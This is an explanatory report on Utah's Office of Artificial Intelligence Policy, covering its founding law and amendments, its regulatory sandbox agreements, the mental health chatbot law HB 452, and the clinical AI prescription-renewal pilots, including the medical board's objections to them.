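# Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its AI Learning Laboratory

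## What is Utah's AI office, and what powers does the law give it?

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is a small unit of the Utah Department of Commerce, which licenses the state's professions and enforces its consumer protection laws. The Utah Legislature created the Office in 2024. Its staff study how people and companies in Utah use artificial intelligence, recommend changes in state law, and sign temporary agreements that let a named company use an AI product despite a state rule that would otherwise prevent it. The law treats the research and the testing done under these agreements as one programme, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory. The Office also calls the testing side the AI Sandbox.

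One reason to have such an office is that many state rules assume a human professional. Lawmakers who allowed only licensed clinicians to renew prescriptions were not thinking about software, and it is hard for legislators to tell whether the rule protects patients from the software or merely keeps it out. Utah's legislators also serve part-time, meeting in regular session for about seven weeks a year. According to *'Trust in technology'*, a report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL on the Office's launch in 2024, Governor Spencer Cox described a new model of government in which the state hires experts, gives innovators room to show what they can do, and then works out the regulations with them.

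The other reason is a fear of acting too late. KSL's *The trust factor* traces Utah's interest in AI rules to lawsuits against social media companies by the Department of Commerce, where Margaret Woolley Busse is executive director. So from the start, the Office has had the job of both helping companies get past old rules and finding places where the state needs new ones.

For the first task, it uses a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes named rules for a company for a limited time, under supervision. Utah already had a general sandbox. In 2021 the Legislature set up an Office of Regulatory Relief inside the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity, where a business in any industry can apply for a temporary waiver of a state law or rule. The 2024 AI law adopted that idea and tied it to a standing research programme on AI.

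### The founding law

That law is Senate Bill 149 (SB 149), the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored it, and Representative Jefferson Moss carried it in the House. Cox signed it on March 13, 2024, and it took effect on May 1. *Utah Enacts First AI-Focused Consumer Protection Legislation in US* (2024), in the National Law Review, calls it the first major state statute on private companies' use of AI, though not strictly the first American law to touch on consumers' dealings with generative AI. The law has two parts with quite different functions.

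The first half covers consumer protection. A business accused of breaking a statute that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the false statement or carried out the unlawful act. A parallel clause in the criminal code covers a person who commits an offence with the help of generative AI, or who intentionally prompts it to commit one. The consumer clause removes a defense but does not reduce what the Division has to prove. For instance, Utah's consumer sales law has a long list of practices that count as deceptive only if the supplier acted "knowingly or intentionally", and SB 149 did not change that condition. The bill did not settle how the condition applies when a chatbot invents a discount that nobody at the company knew about.

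SB 149 also created two disclosure duties. An ordinary business using AI to deal with a consumer had to say so if the consumer asked. People in a regulated occupation (one for which the Department of Commerce requires a licence or state certification) had to disclose this without being asked, either aloud at the start of a conversation or in an electronic message before a written exchange. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $2,500.

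Under the same passage, nothing in the disclosure rules allows anyone to provide the services of a regulated occupation through generative AI without meeting that occupation's requirements. Telling a patient "I am an AI" therefore does not make it lawful for software to do a clinician's job, and a company that wants to try this needs some other permission.

The second half of SB 149 contains the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created the Office and the Learning Laboratory. It also introduced the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract between a company, the Office and the relevant state agencies. In the 2024 text, mitigation consisted mostly of softer consequences: terms on when a company would owe restitution to users, a cure period (time to correct a violation before any penalty), lower civil fines, and other terms suited to the product. The text mentioned rules that an agreement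 had "expressly waived or modified" only in passing, in a clause on the requirements that still bind a participant.

The Legislature set the Act to lapse on May 1, 2025, one year after it took effect.

### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Cullimore and Moss introduced two more bills in 2025. SB 226, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), cut back the disclosure duties. An ordinary business now has to disclose its use of AI only when someone makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Professionals have to disclose it unprompted only in a "high-risk" interaction. For example, a dentist still has to disclose that a chatbot is giving advice about a toothache, but no longer has to do so when it only gives out opening hours.

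An interaction is high-risk if it involves collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or if it provides personalised advice on which someone could reasonably rely for a significant personal decision, such as financial, legal, medical or mental health advice. The Division of Consumer Protection can add others by rule. The enacted text joins the first two conditions with "or", so either is enough. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025), a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, joins them with "and", which makes the category seem much narrower than it is.

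SB 226 also added a safe harbour, under which the state will not pursue a business for a missing disclosure if the AI itself makes clear, at the start and throughout the conversation, that it is an AI. For most companies, a permanent label on the chat window is probably cheaper than working out which conversations are high-risk, so the narrower duty may change less in practice than its wording suggests.

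The second bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (SB 332, 2025), only moved the Act's repeal date from May 1, 2025 to July 1, 2027. SB 226 contained the same change. Bills from that session ordinarily took effect on May 7, six days after the Act would have expired, so both bills allowed the extension to start on the governor's signature if two thirds of each house approved. Cox signed both in late March, along with HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots that grew out of the Office's research.

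HB 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), made larger changes to the Office itself. Representative Paul Cutler sponsored the bill in the House and Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. It took effect on May 6, 2026. Its main addition is the joint interpretation agreement, a contract that clarifies how an existing state rule applies to an AI product without waiving the rule. This helps companies whose lawyers can't tell whether a rule forbids their product. Before HB 320, such a company could either ask for relief it might not need or guess whether the rule applied.

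HB 320 also allowed more public bodies to sign agreements with the Office. The 2024 Act provided only for state agencies. Courts, state-funded schools and universities, and local governments such as cities and counties can now sign too, when the rule in question is theirs. For example, a school district with its own policy on pupils' data could agree with the Office and a tutoring company on how that policy applies.

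Three other changes affect how far the public can rely on the scheme. The Office must now audit each participant regularly while its agreement is in force. The 2024 text only allowed it to set extra cybersecurity audits for products it considered riskier. The definition of a regulatory mitigation agreement now begins with permission to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede that use, which the earlier text expressed less plainly, through fines and cure periods. The Laboratory's purposes now include encouraging the "responsible deployment" of AI in Utah rather than its "development". The new phrase is more accurate, because a company that signs an agreement is usually offering a product to the public.

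HB 320 removed some protections, however. The 2024 Act required participants to report immediately to the Office any incident that led to consumer harm, a privacy breach or unauthorised use of data, but HB 320 repealed that section. It also removed the Office's obligations to make rules on participants' cybersecurity and use of data, and to set benchmarks with participants and assess the outcomes. The Office must still make rules on what participants report, and every agreement must include reporting terms that serve the audits. Either the rules or the agreements could require incident reporting, but that is now up to the Office and its partners rather than set by statute for every participant.

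### Duties and limits

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) now requires the Office to run the Learning Laboratory and set a learning agenda, meaning the AI policy questions it chooses to study. The Office must also consult businesses and others about possible regulation. It must make rules on what participants disclose to consumers, what they report to the Office, and when an agreement can run longer than its first term. It may also publish guidance for consumers.

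Before November 30 each year, the Office must report to the Business and Labor Interim Committee, a panel of legislators that works between sessions. The report must cover the learning agenda, the Laboratory's findings and outcomes, every agreement the Office has signed (a requirement added by HB 320) and the laws it recommends. The Office also speaks to the committee in person. According to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?*, its director told members in September 2026 that they could consider protecting whistleblowers and making AI companies report their systems' capabilities. The Office normally influences legislation this way, by making suggestions that interested legislators turn into bills.

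The Office can make rules only for running the Laboratory. It cannot by itself change statutes, which belong to the Legislature, or licensing rules, which belong to the agencies that issue them. It also cannot grant regulatory relief alone, because the head of the relevant agency, court system, school or local government must be a party to the agreement.

Relief is also narrow, because any requirement that an agreement does not expressly waive, modify or clarify still applies to the company in full. A state cannot suspend federal law, so a Utah agreement cannot excuse a company from federal health privacy law or the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices. The Division of Consumer Protection, not the Office, enforces the consumer disclosure rules. The Office can, however, end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

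### The people

Zach Boyd has directed the Office from the beginning. The Department of Commerce announced his appointment on April 30, 2024, the day before SB 149 took effect, in a release carried by TechBuzz News (2024). Boyd is a mathematician on long-term leave from Brigham Young University, where he taught applied and computational mathematics and ran a research group that applies machine learning and mathematical modelling to psychology, economics and social networks. He previously worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of North Carolina.

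The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* lists nine people, including a part-time academic who works as a policy consultant and a legal intern. Alice Schwarze, who also builds mathematical models of social systems, and Binod Borah work on research. The others handle policy, regulation and outreach, and one policy adviser manages the governor's Pro-Human AI Initiative, a wider state effort to keep AI under human guidance. This is a small team for an office that has to run a research programme, negotiate contracts, audit every participant and advise the Legislature. None of the four bills that shaped the Office appropriated money for it, so its funding depends on the state's ordinary budget.

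Busse, who appoints the Office's director, taught political science as an adjunct at Brigham Young University and helped lead the Social Enterprise Initiative at Harvard Business School before coming to Commerce. Her department also contains the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), directed by Mark Steinagel, which licenses doctors, therapists and other professionals and co-signs the Office's clinical agreements. The second signature, which the law requires, is a real check because DOPL knows the professions and is responsible for their standards. However, the check is weaker in clinical cases because Busse oversees both of the units that sign.

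### The repeal date

The Act still expires on July 1, 2027, according to the Utah Legislature's *Repeal dates* (2025), the part of the state code that covers such deadlines. HB 320 enlarged the Office's powers but did not postpone the repeal. If legislators do nothing, the Office, the Learning Laboratory and the authority to sign or extend agreements will end. The rule that AI is no defence, the disclosure duties and the law on mental health chatbots would survive because they are in other chapters, so Utah would keep its AI consumer law without the body that studies whether it works. The Act has no clause on agreements still running on the day of repeal, such as a 12-month agreement signed in the autumn of 2026.

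The last regular session before the deadline begins on January 19, 2027. An extension should be easier to time than it was in 2025, because an ordinary bill takes effect in early May, well before July, without a two-thirds vote. The politics are less predictable. Cullimore, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of all four bills, lost his seat to a Democrat, Shana Anderson, in November 2026 (KSL, *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*). Moss had already left the House in 2025 to head the Governor's Office of Economic Opportunity. Republicans keep their majority in both chambers. The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘We’ve got to do a better job’* (2026) names the incoming Senate president as Evan Vickers, a pharmacist from Cedar City, who will take over while the Office's best-known pilots are letting AI renew prescriptions.

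## How does the Learning Laboratory turn a test into a rule?

In 2024, the Office planned to choose a question, let a company try its product under a temporary agreement, collect data, and then recommend a permanent rule to the Legislature. When the Office opened, Boyd told KSL that temporary deployments would give the state preliminary data to make "smart, permanent policy" at the end of each trial. TechBuzz News (2024), covering the July 8 launch, also reported that the Office would find out which policies work before recommending them.

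In practice, the learning agenda and regulatory mitigation are only loosely connected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) called them "two distinct processes". For the agenda, the staff study a topic, consult the people it affects and recommend policy. Mitigation gives a company legal certainty and lets the Office watch the product in use. Either can inform the other, but the Act does not require the Office to finish, or even start, a test before recommending a bill.

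According to the same briefing, a topic should raise a substantive AI issue, matter locally, fit the Office's resources and have a realistic chance of leading to a new law or regulation. The last criterion suits a small team, though it favours questions on which legislators already want to act. The Office's *Policy Work* lists mental health as the topic for 2024 and data provenance (how people can tell whether an image or document is authentic) for 2025. The provenance study helped inform HB 276, a 2026 law on deepfakes. The current topics are health care, liability, and AI agents that book, buy or negotiate on someone's behalf.

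### Applying for an agreement

Under the Utah Legislature's Act, a company that wants an agreement must show the Office five things:

1. It has the technical expertise to develop and use the product responsibly, or to supervise its use.
2. It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
3. The product offers potentially substantial benefits to consumers that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rules.
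4. It has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks.
5. The scale, scope and length of the test are suitably limited, given the risks.

The third condition is fairly easy to meet, because it requires only possible benefits that "may" outweigh the risks. Much therefore depends on how carefully the Office reviews each application.

The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps, written with health care products in mind. The first is an informal conversation, which either the Office or the company can start. The company then sends a proposal of 2 to 10 pages describing its background, the product, the relief it wants and the proposed pilot. In the third step, the staff score the proposal against a rubric, meet the company to discuss it and bring in the relevant agencies.

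The fourth step is an extended proposal of 20 to 50 pages or more, covering how the product works and how the company will introduce it and manage the risks. If the staff are satisfied, they send the proposal to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health expertise. In the fifth step, the company and the Office meet to go through the findings, and the company may have to revise its plan.

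Next, the company demonstrates the product or gives the staff a test version, which they try to make fail. It also hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy, along with its own test cases if the product uses generative AI. Finally, the company and the Office negotiate and sign the contract. The Office publishes the signed contract with the extended proposal attached, minus any confidential parts.

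A company can complete this process without having every safeguard in place, because the Office does not require a favourable answer to every question in the rubric and generally accepts concrete commitments to add features later. The Office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* tells the public that the state tests technology "before it reaches your doctor, your bank, or your community". That describes the demonstration at step six better than the pilot, in which the company offers the product to real users.

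### Terms, duration and reporting

Every agreement must specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards, the regulatory relief, what the company tells consumers, and the reporting that the Office needs for its audits. The limits can cover the number and type of users or the area where the company may operate.

The relief can include an exemption, which lets the company do something that a rule forbids, or a cap on penalties, which leaves the rule in place but limits what the company pays for breaking it. The agreement can also include a cure period, such as 30 days, for fixing violations. A safe harbour protects the company from state enforcement as long as it follows the standards it negotiated.

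All other law still applies. Nothing in the Act takes away an injured patient's right to sue the company, and the safe harbour the Office describes covers only enforcement by the state. Suing the state would be much harder, because the Act disclaims the state's responsibility for losses arising from a participant's involvement. Under the Act, signing an agreement is also not a state endorsement of the product.

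A first agreement can last up to 12 months. The company can request a 12-month extension at least 30 days before the agreement ends, and the Office can grant two extensions, for a maximum of 36 months in total. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right to stay in the programme. If the company breaks the law or the agreement, the Office can remove it immediately, and the usual civil and criminal penalties apply.

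Once the product is in use, the company sends the Office monthly data on performance, safety and adverse events, and they meet monthly to discuss it. Each quarter the company sends a fuller report, and the Office also expects a public report that discloses how often human reviewers disagreed with the AI, compared with how often humans disagree with each other. By the end of the eleventh month, the company reports on the pilot's safety, benefits and lessons, and can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

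That last request is the step that is supposed to turn a test into a rule. Because the company writes the report and has an obvious interest in the answer, the Office's audits matter a good deal. The Office also sets the reporting calendar by policy. The statute does not fix one, and the Utah Administrative Code's *General Participation Requirements* (2024) left the Office to decide which reports to request.

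### The mental health inquiry

Busse explained in KUER's *Utah's new Office of Artificial Intelligence will first focus on mental health* (2024) that mental health came first because Utah had great need and too few services, and because the subject raised several AI questions at once, including data privacy. The subject also fell within her department, which licenses therapists. A chatbot can hold a conversation that would count as therapy if a person held it, but the state has no licence for software. At the launch, Busse asked which chatbot activities should require a licence.

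The Office considered three ways of treating such a product. The state could regulate it like a human professional, with training, supervision and a defined scope of practice. It could treat it like a medical device, with evidence of safety and efficacy required before sale and monitoring afterwards. Or it could treat it like ordinary software, relying on good development practices and voluntary codes. The Office's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), a presentation to legislators dated October 16, said that direct licensing faced "numerous obstacles" and that a ban would stifle innovation, which might itself harm consumers. A paper that Boyd co-wrote similarly argues, according to the University of Utah's SCI Institute, that regulators cannot entirely stamp out the use of AI for mental health and should weigh its benefits as well as its risks.

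The inquiry began on July 1, 2024. By October the staff had spoken with hundreds of people, including clinicians, insurers, health systems, academics and a working group of legislators, and had held a public input session. They had also surveyed licensed professionals. About 16% of respondents used AI tools in their practice, and 6% recommended them to clients. In addition, 15% had clients who reported using AI for their mental health, and 5% had clients who reported harm from it.

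The Office came to cite the 5% figure regularly when arguing for legislation. It is a weak measure of how common harm is, because it counts therapists rather than users and misses everyone who talks to a chatbot but has no therapist. The briefing did not describe the harms or give the number of respondents. Still, if the 5% all belong to the 15% whose clients used AI, a third of the therapists with such clients had heard of some harm.

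The October presentation made three proposals:

- **Consumer protection:** ban the sale of users' data, restrict advertising, put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement, and make companies disclose what their apps can and cannot do.
- **Licensed professionals:** clarify that clinicians may use AI but remain responsible for care.
- **Developers:** give companies whose chatbots do something close to a therapist's work a duty of care towards users, along with a safe harbour if they meet safety standards.

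### The ElizaChat agreement

ElizaChat, a startup from Lehi, Utah, was the first company to apply for mitigation. Schools can offer its chatbot to teenagers for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals. ElizaChat's chief executive, Dave Barney, said at the Office's launch that the more the company showed the state, the better its chance to shape policy.

The Office announced the agreement on December 2, 2024. It gives ElizaChat 30 days to correct any case in which the app inadvertently provides mental health therapy, which requires a licence (TechBuzz News, 2024). The agreement does not allow the company to offer therapy. In KUER's *In its first year of work, Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices* (2025), Boyd said that ElizaChat had designed the app to stay outside licensed work but worried that it might do such work by accident. In exchange for the 30 days,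 the company agreed to share data and commit to a safety plan.

Under that plan, ElizaChat must have a protocol for referring severe cases to trusted adults. If the app strays into therapy, the company must connect the user with a licensed therapist. The company also agreed to start with trusted testers, including the Office, and add users gradually. For a pupil in danger, the referral protocol matters far more than the cure period, which only affects when the state can penalise the company.

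### What HB 452 requires

HB 452 took effect on May 7, 2025, and most of it is in the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025). The law covers a generative AI chatbot if its conversations resemble confidential conversations with a therapist and its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. It excludes apps that only play scripted exercises or match people with human therapists. It is harder to tell whether the law covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Many people confide in one, but that alone does not bring it under the law.

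The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before a person first uses it, at the start of a conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The supplier cannot sell or share what users type or their identifiable health information, except health information that a provider requests with the user's consent, that the user wants sent to a health plan, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work.

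Advertising is legal if the chatbot labels it clearly and discloses any sponsorship. However, the supplier cannot use what someone has typed to choose or tailor an advertisement, or to decide whether to show one, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. An app could show a labelled advertisement for a sleep aid, but not because the user had mentioned insomnia. The chatbot can still recommend a therapist.

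The Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. It can also go to court, where a judge can impose the same fine, order the supplier to give up money it made from the violation, and impose a further penalty of up to $5,000 for each breach of an order. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so a company that failed to label its chatbot for a month might owe up to $2,500 in total or up to $2,500 for every conversation.

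The rest of HB 452 gives suppliers a defence against state accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under its licensing law, including practising without a licence. To use it, a supplier must have a written policy, file it with DOPL, follow it, and keep records of its models, training data, privacy practices and safety work. The policy must describe 15 procedures. These include involving licensed therapists in development, responding in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and testing that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. BSRB's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Practitioners* (2025), a collection by a Kansas licensing board, reproduces the full bill.

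In the statute, the therapist and risk standards are only conditions of the defence, so a supplier can ignore them if it is willing to go without that defence. KUER described them as requirements for every product. The risk standard is demanding as written, but the law gives no method for measuring whether a product meets it.

Filing a policy also does not mean that the state has approved it. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) carries a $400 fee and requires the supplier to certify that its policy meets the law. The form warns that a deficient policy might not support the defence. The supplier must also certify that its product is a mental health chatbot, which would make it hard to argue later that the law does not apply.

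HB 452 is milder than the Office's October proposals. It omits the proposed duty of care and the proposed requirement for human oversight until a product has proved safe. It also replaces the proposed third-party audit with "regular, objective reviews", which the company can carry out itself. However, it gives developers less legal protection than the Office had suggested, because the defence does not cover negligence claims. Utah still restricts companies less than Illinois and Nevada, which in 2025 both barred AI from providing therapy by itself.

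### Did a test produce the law?

State agencies credit the Learning Laboratory with HB 452 to varying degrees. A release carried by Utah Policy's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announces best practices from groundbreaking study* called HB 452 the first bill to emerge from the laboratory's mental health agenda. The State of Utah's *About the Initiative* says the research "directly contributed" to the bill, while the Office's page on its policy work says only that it "helped inform" the bill. The dates support these claims about the inquiry, but not the idea that a product test came first.

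| Date | Inquiry and law | ElizaChat |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Office begins its inquiry | The company is the first applicant |
| October 16, 2024 | The Office presents its three proposals | No agreement yet |
| November 19, 2024 | The Office announces that it has made its recommendations | No agreement yet |
| December 2, 2024 | Drafting of the bill continues | The Office announces the agreement |
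| February 7, 2025 | Date on the introduced text of HB 452 | |
| Late March 2025 | Governor Cox signs HB 452 | |
| April 24, 2025 | | Ten pupils have signed up for an Illinois pilot |
| May 7, 2025 | HB 452 takes effect | |

The October presentation, given nearly seven weeks before the ElizaChat announcement, contained the main ideas of HB 452. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that by November 19 the Office was concluding the inquiry and asking the public what to study next.

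Early results could still have affected the bill's wording. The Office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) lists the ElizaChat agreement as signed and the bill's language as still in progress, so trusted testers had some weeks in which they might have found something useful. Boyd said in Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director* (spring 2025) that the company was sharing data with the state and that this had been educational. But there is no public evidence that pupils used the app before Cox signed the bill, or that test data changed the bill.

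The earliest known school pilot was in Illinois, where Utah's agreement did not apply, and HB 452 was already law before the pilot's planned start. According to The Record's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program*, a school district north of Chicago aimed to start on May 1, 2025, and 10 of about 200 eligible pupils had signed up a week earlier.

The company probably influenced the law more simply, by explaining its legal problem. ElizaChat feared being accused of unlicensed practice, and HB 452 offers a defence against that accusation. The Office could learn of this problem from months of talks with an applicant, without any experiment. Such talks are a reasonable way to find a gap in the law, but they cannot show whether the chatbot recognises a pupil at risk.

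The Utah pilot was meant to answer that question. The Office's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, to evaluate how well the app identifies risks and how reliably it brings in a human. The page does not name the districts or give results. The first term could not run past December 2025 without an extension, and the page does not mention one.

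### Guidance for therapists

The Office's proposal on licensed professionals led to guidance rather than a statute. On April 30, 2025, the Office released a letter it had prepared with DOPL (TechBuzz News, 2025). The Office's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) is 54 pages long and covers uses from transcribing sessions to talk therapy by a bot. Boyd told KUER that professionals had asked where they could experiment and what the state would consider unethical.

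The letter tells therapists to explain an AI tool's benefits, risks and data practices to patients and get their informed consent. It also says they should check how the vendor handles data and sign a business associate agreement, the contract that federal health privacy law requires when an outside company handles patient data for a provider.

Therapists should also read AI-written text thoroughly before putting it in a patient's record or using it to decide on treatment. They should use their own judgment on any diagnosis the software suggests, and check its output more often when the risk is higher. The letter warns that AI tends to be less reliable on rare or unprecedented cases, the ones where a therapist might most want a second opinion. If patients use a bot directly, the therapist should know what it does in an emergency and have a plan for when it fails.

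LaShawn Williams, a clinical social worker who received the letter, told KUER that it matched what she and other providers already knew, though she was glad to see it. Some of her clients ask a chatbot to analyse a text message, and she has them bring the answer to their session. The letter's advice on vendors and contracts is less useful in these cases, because the client chose the tool and may have shared the message before the therapist hears about it.

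## What have the medical pilots shown, and why do doctors object?

By October 2026, the Office had signed agreements on clinical AI with six companies. Three of the products renew existing prescriptions. The others help diagnose dental disease, treat mild acne, and guide patients through physical therapy after childbirth. All six agreements relax Utah's rules on who may practise a health profession.

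| Company | Date | Task | Rule relaxed | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentacor | 2025 | Diagnosing dental conditions from X-rays | Dental practice rules | A clinician checks the AI's work before it affects care |
| Doctronic | Signed October 2025 | Renewing about 190 common medicines | Unprofessional conduct laws | Phase one in summer 2026: a physician approves every renewal |
| Legion Health | Spring 2026 | Renewing psychiatric medicines | Enforcement against AI-authorised telehealth renewals | Starts with a physician approving each of the first 250 |
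| August AI | October 2026 | Renewing existing prescriptions | Medical practice rules | Starts with a physician approving every renewal |
| Nolla Health | October 2026 | Diagnosing and treating mild acne | Medical practice rules | Starts with two physicians approving every prescription |
| Expect Fitness | October 2026 | Physical therapy after childbirth | Physical therapy practice rules | Starts under direct human oversight |

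Dentacor has the oldest of these agreements. Its mobile dental hygiene service visits shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing, according to the Office's *Dentacor*, and the pilot tests whether AI can help the service treat more people safely. But most of the public data and most of the criticism concern Doctronic, a New York startup.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Office signed the Doctronic agreement in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) dates the service's launch to December, before the announcement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions.

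A Utah resident visits a special Doctronic website and confirms their identity. The chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a doctor, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described. The patient pays $4.

The pilot covers drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

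The agreement has three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends the renewal directly and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the review the state has described.

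Originally, Doctronic could leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250, and the Office must still approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. Deseret News (2026) counted nine groups in April, so moving the whole formulary out of phase one would take at least 2,250 renewals.

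Doctronic is probably a long way from that. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER obtained data the company had reported to the state for January to September 2026. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold, at most two of the nine groups could have reached 250 by the end of September.

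The state has not announced that any group has entered phase two. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the Office's FAQ lists no extension. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running on December 1, so either the Office extended the agreement without much publicity or the description was out of date.

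### What the first results show

Before the pilot, the main evidence was a company study from July 2025. Doctronic's AI reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five urgent-care telehealth cases and chose a compatible treatment plan in 99%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). However, the study covered treatment of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine for another three months.

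In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians would also have approved 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations necessary and 31% overly cautious.

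So, out of every 100 cases:

- The AI recommended renewing about 72. The first physician agreed with about 66 of these, the second physician accepted about 4 more, and about 2 remained in dispute.
- The AI escalated about 28. Physicians thought that about 19 needed a doctor and about 9 did not.

These figures are encouraging but have three weaknesses. First, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. Second, the process behind the 97% figure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. Third, the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they were unlikely to catch anything it failed to ask about or could not see.

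The Office welcomed the unnecessary escalations. It said that reducing them would eventually improve access but that it was not rushing to do so, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

The Office has since begun an independent review with 10 volunteer clinicians. Data that KUER published in October include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed fewer than 600 renewals and physicians reviewed them all, those 13 are more than 2% of the total, roughly in line with the 3% left over in the May results. In phase one, a physician can stop a renewal before the patient gets it, so these were not injuries. In phase two, the same errors could reach the pharmacy before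 a physician reviews them.

Doctronic says it has had no adverse events. Earlier in the year, the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious safety incidents and said the company had rated its disagreements as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside security testers found weaknesses when they deliberately misused the system, but the Office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

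There is much less evidence of benefit. The Office expected the pilot to reduce gaps in treatment and help people who live far from a doctor. But it said it had only anecdotes so far, because it had postponed most measures of benefit until later phases. The pilot therefore can't yet show whether patients take their medicines more reliably.

### How much can a few hundred cases prove?

Legion Health's agreement sets clearer thresholds for success. Its AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and must escalate if it detects suicidality, mania or pregnancy. According to the Office's comparison of Legion and Doctronic, the AI's decisions must match physicians' judgments in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

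Legion can therefore have at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would mean 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 cases, and its 97% rate would mean 7 or 8. If Legion's reviewers count disagreements the same way, neither result would pass.

Agreement also doesn't prove safety. If 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, or about one renewal in 83, at 95% confidence. A harm that common would have about a 5% chance of never appearing in 250 cases. After 1,000 renewals without serious harm, the upper limit would fall to about 0.3%. These limits assume that someone notices the harm, which is hard when an unsuitable medicine does its damage slowly.

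### The Medical Licensing Board's letter

The state's Medical Licensing Board advises DOPL on the regulation of doctors. Its chair, Alan Smith, and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The board recommended suspending the pilot immediately in a letter dated April 20, 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

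The Board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and decide whether the medicine still works. Otherwise, it said, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board also objected that the state had not consulted it, and said that people with medical backgrounds must review such projects before they start.

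Steinagel and Boyd refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. A physician was still approving every renewal, so they saw no reason to suspend the pilot. They invited the Board to review the data and future proposals, but reminded members that the Board could issue such letters only through public meetings.

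Their answer is a good defence of phase one but a weaker response to the Board's main objection, because the pilot is designed to find out whether physicians can stop reviewing each renewal. If the Board is right that every refill needs a clinician's judgment, phases two and three are unsafe however well phase one goes.

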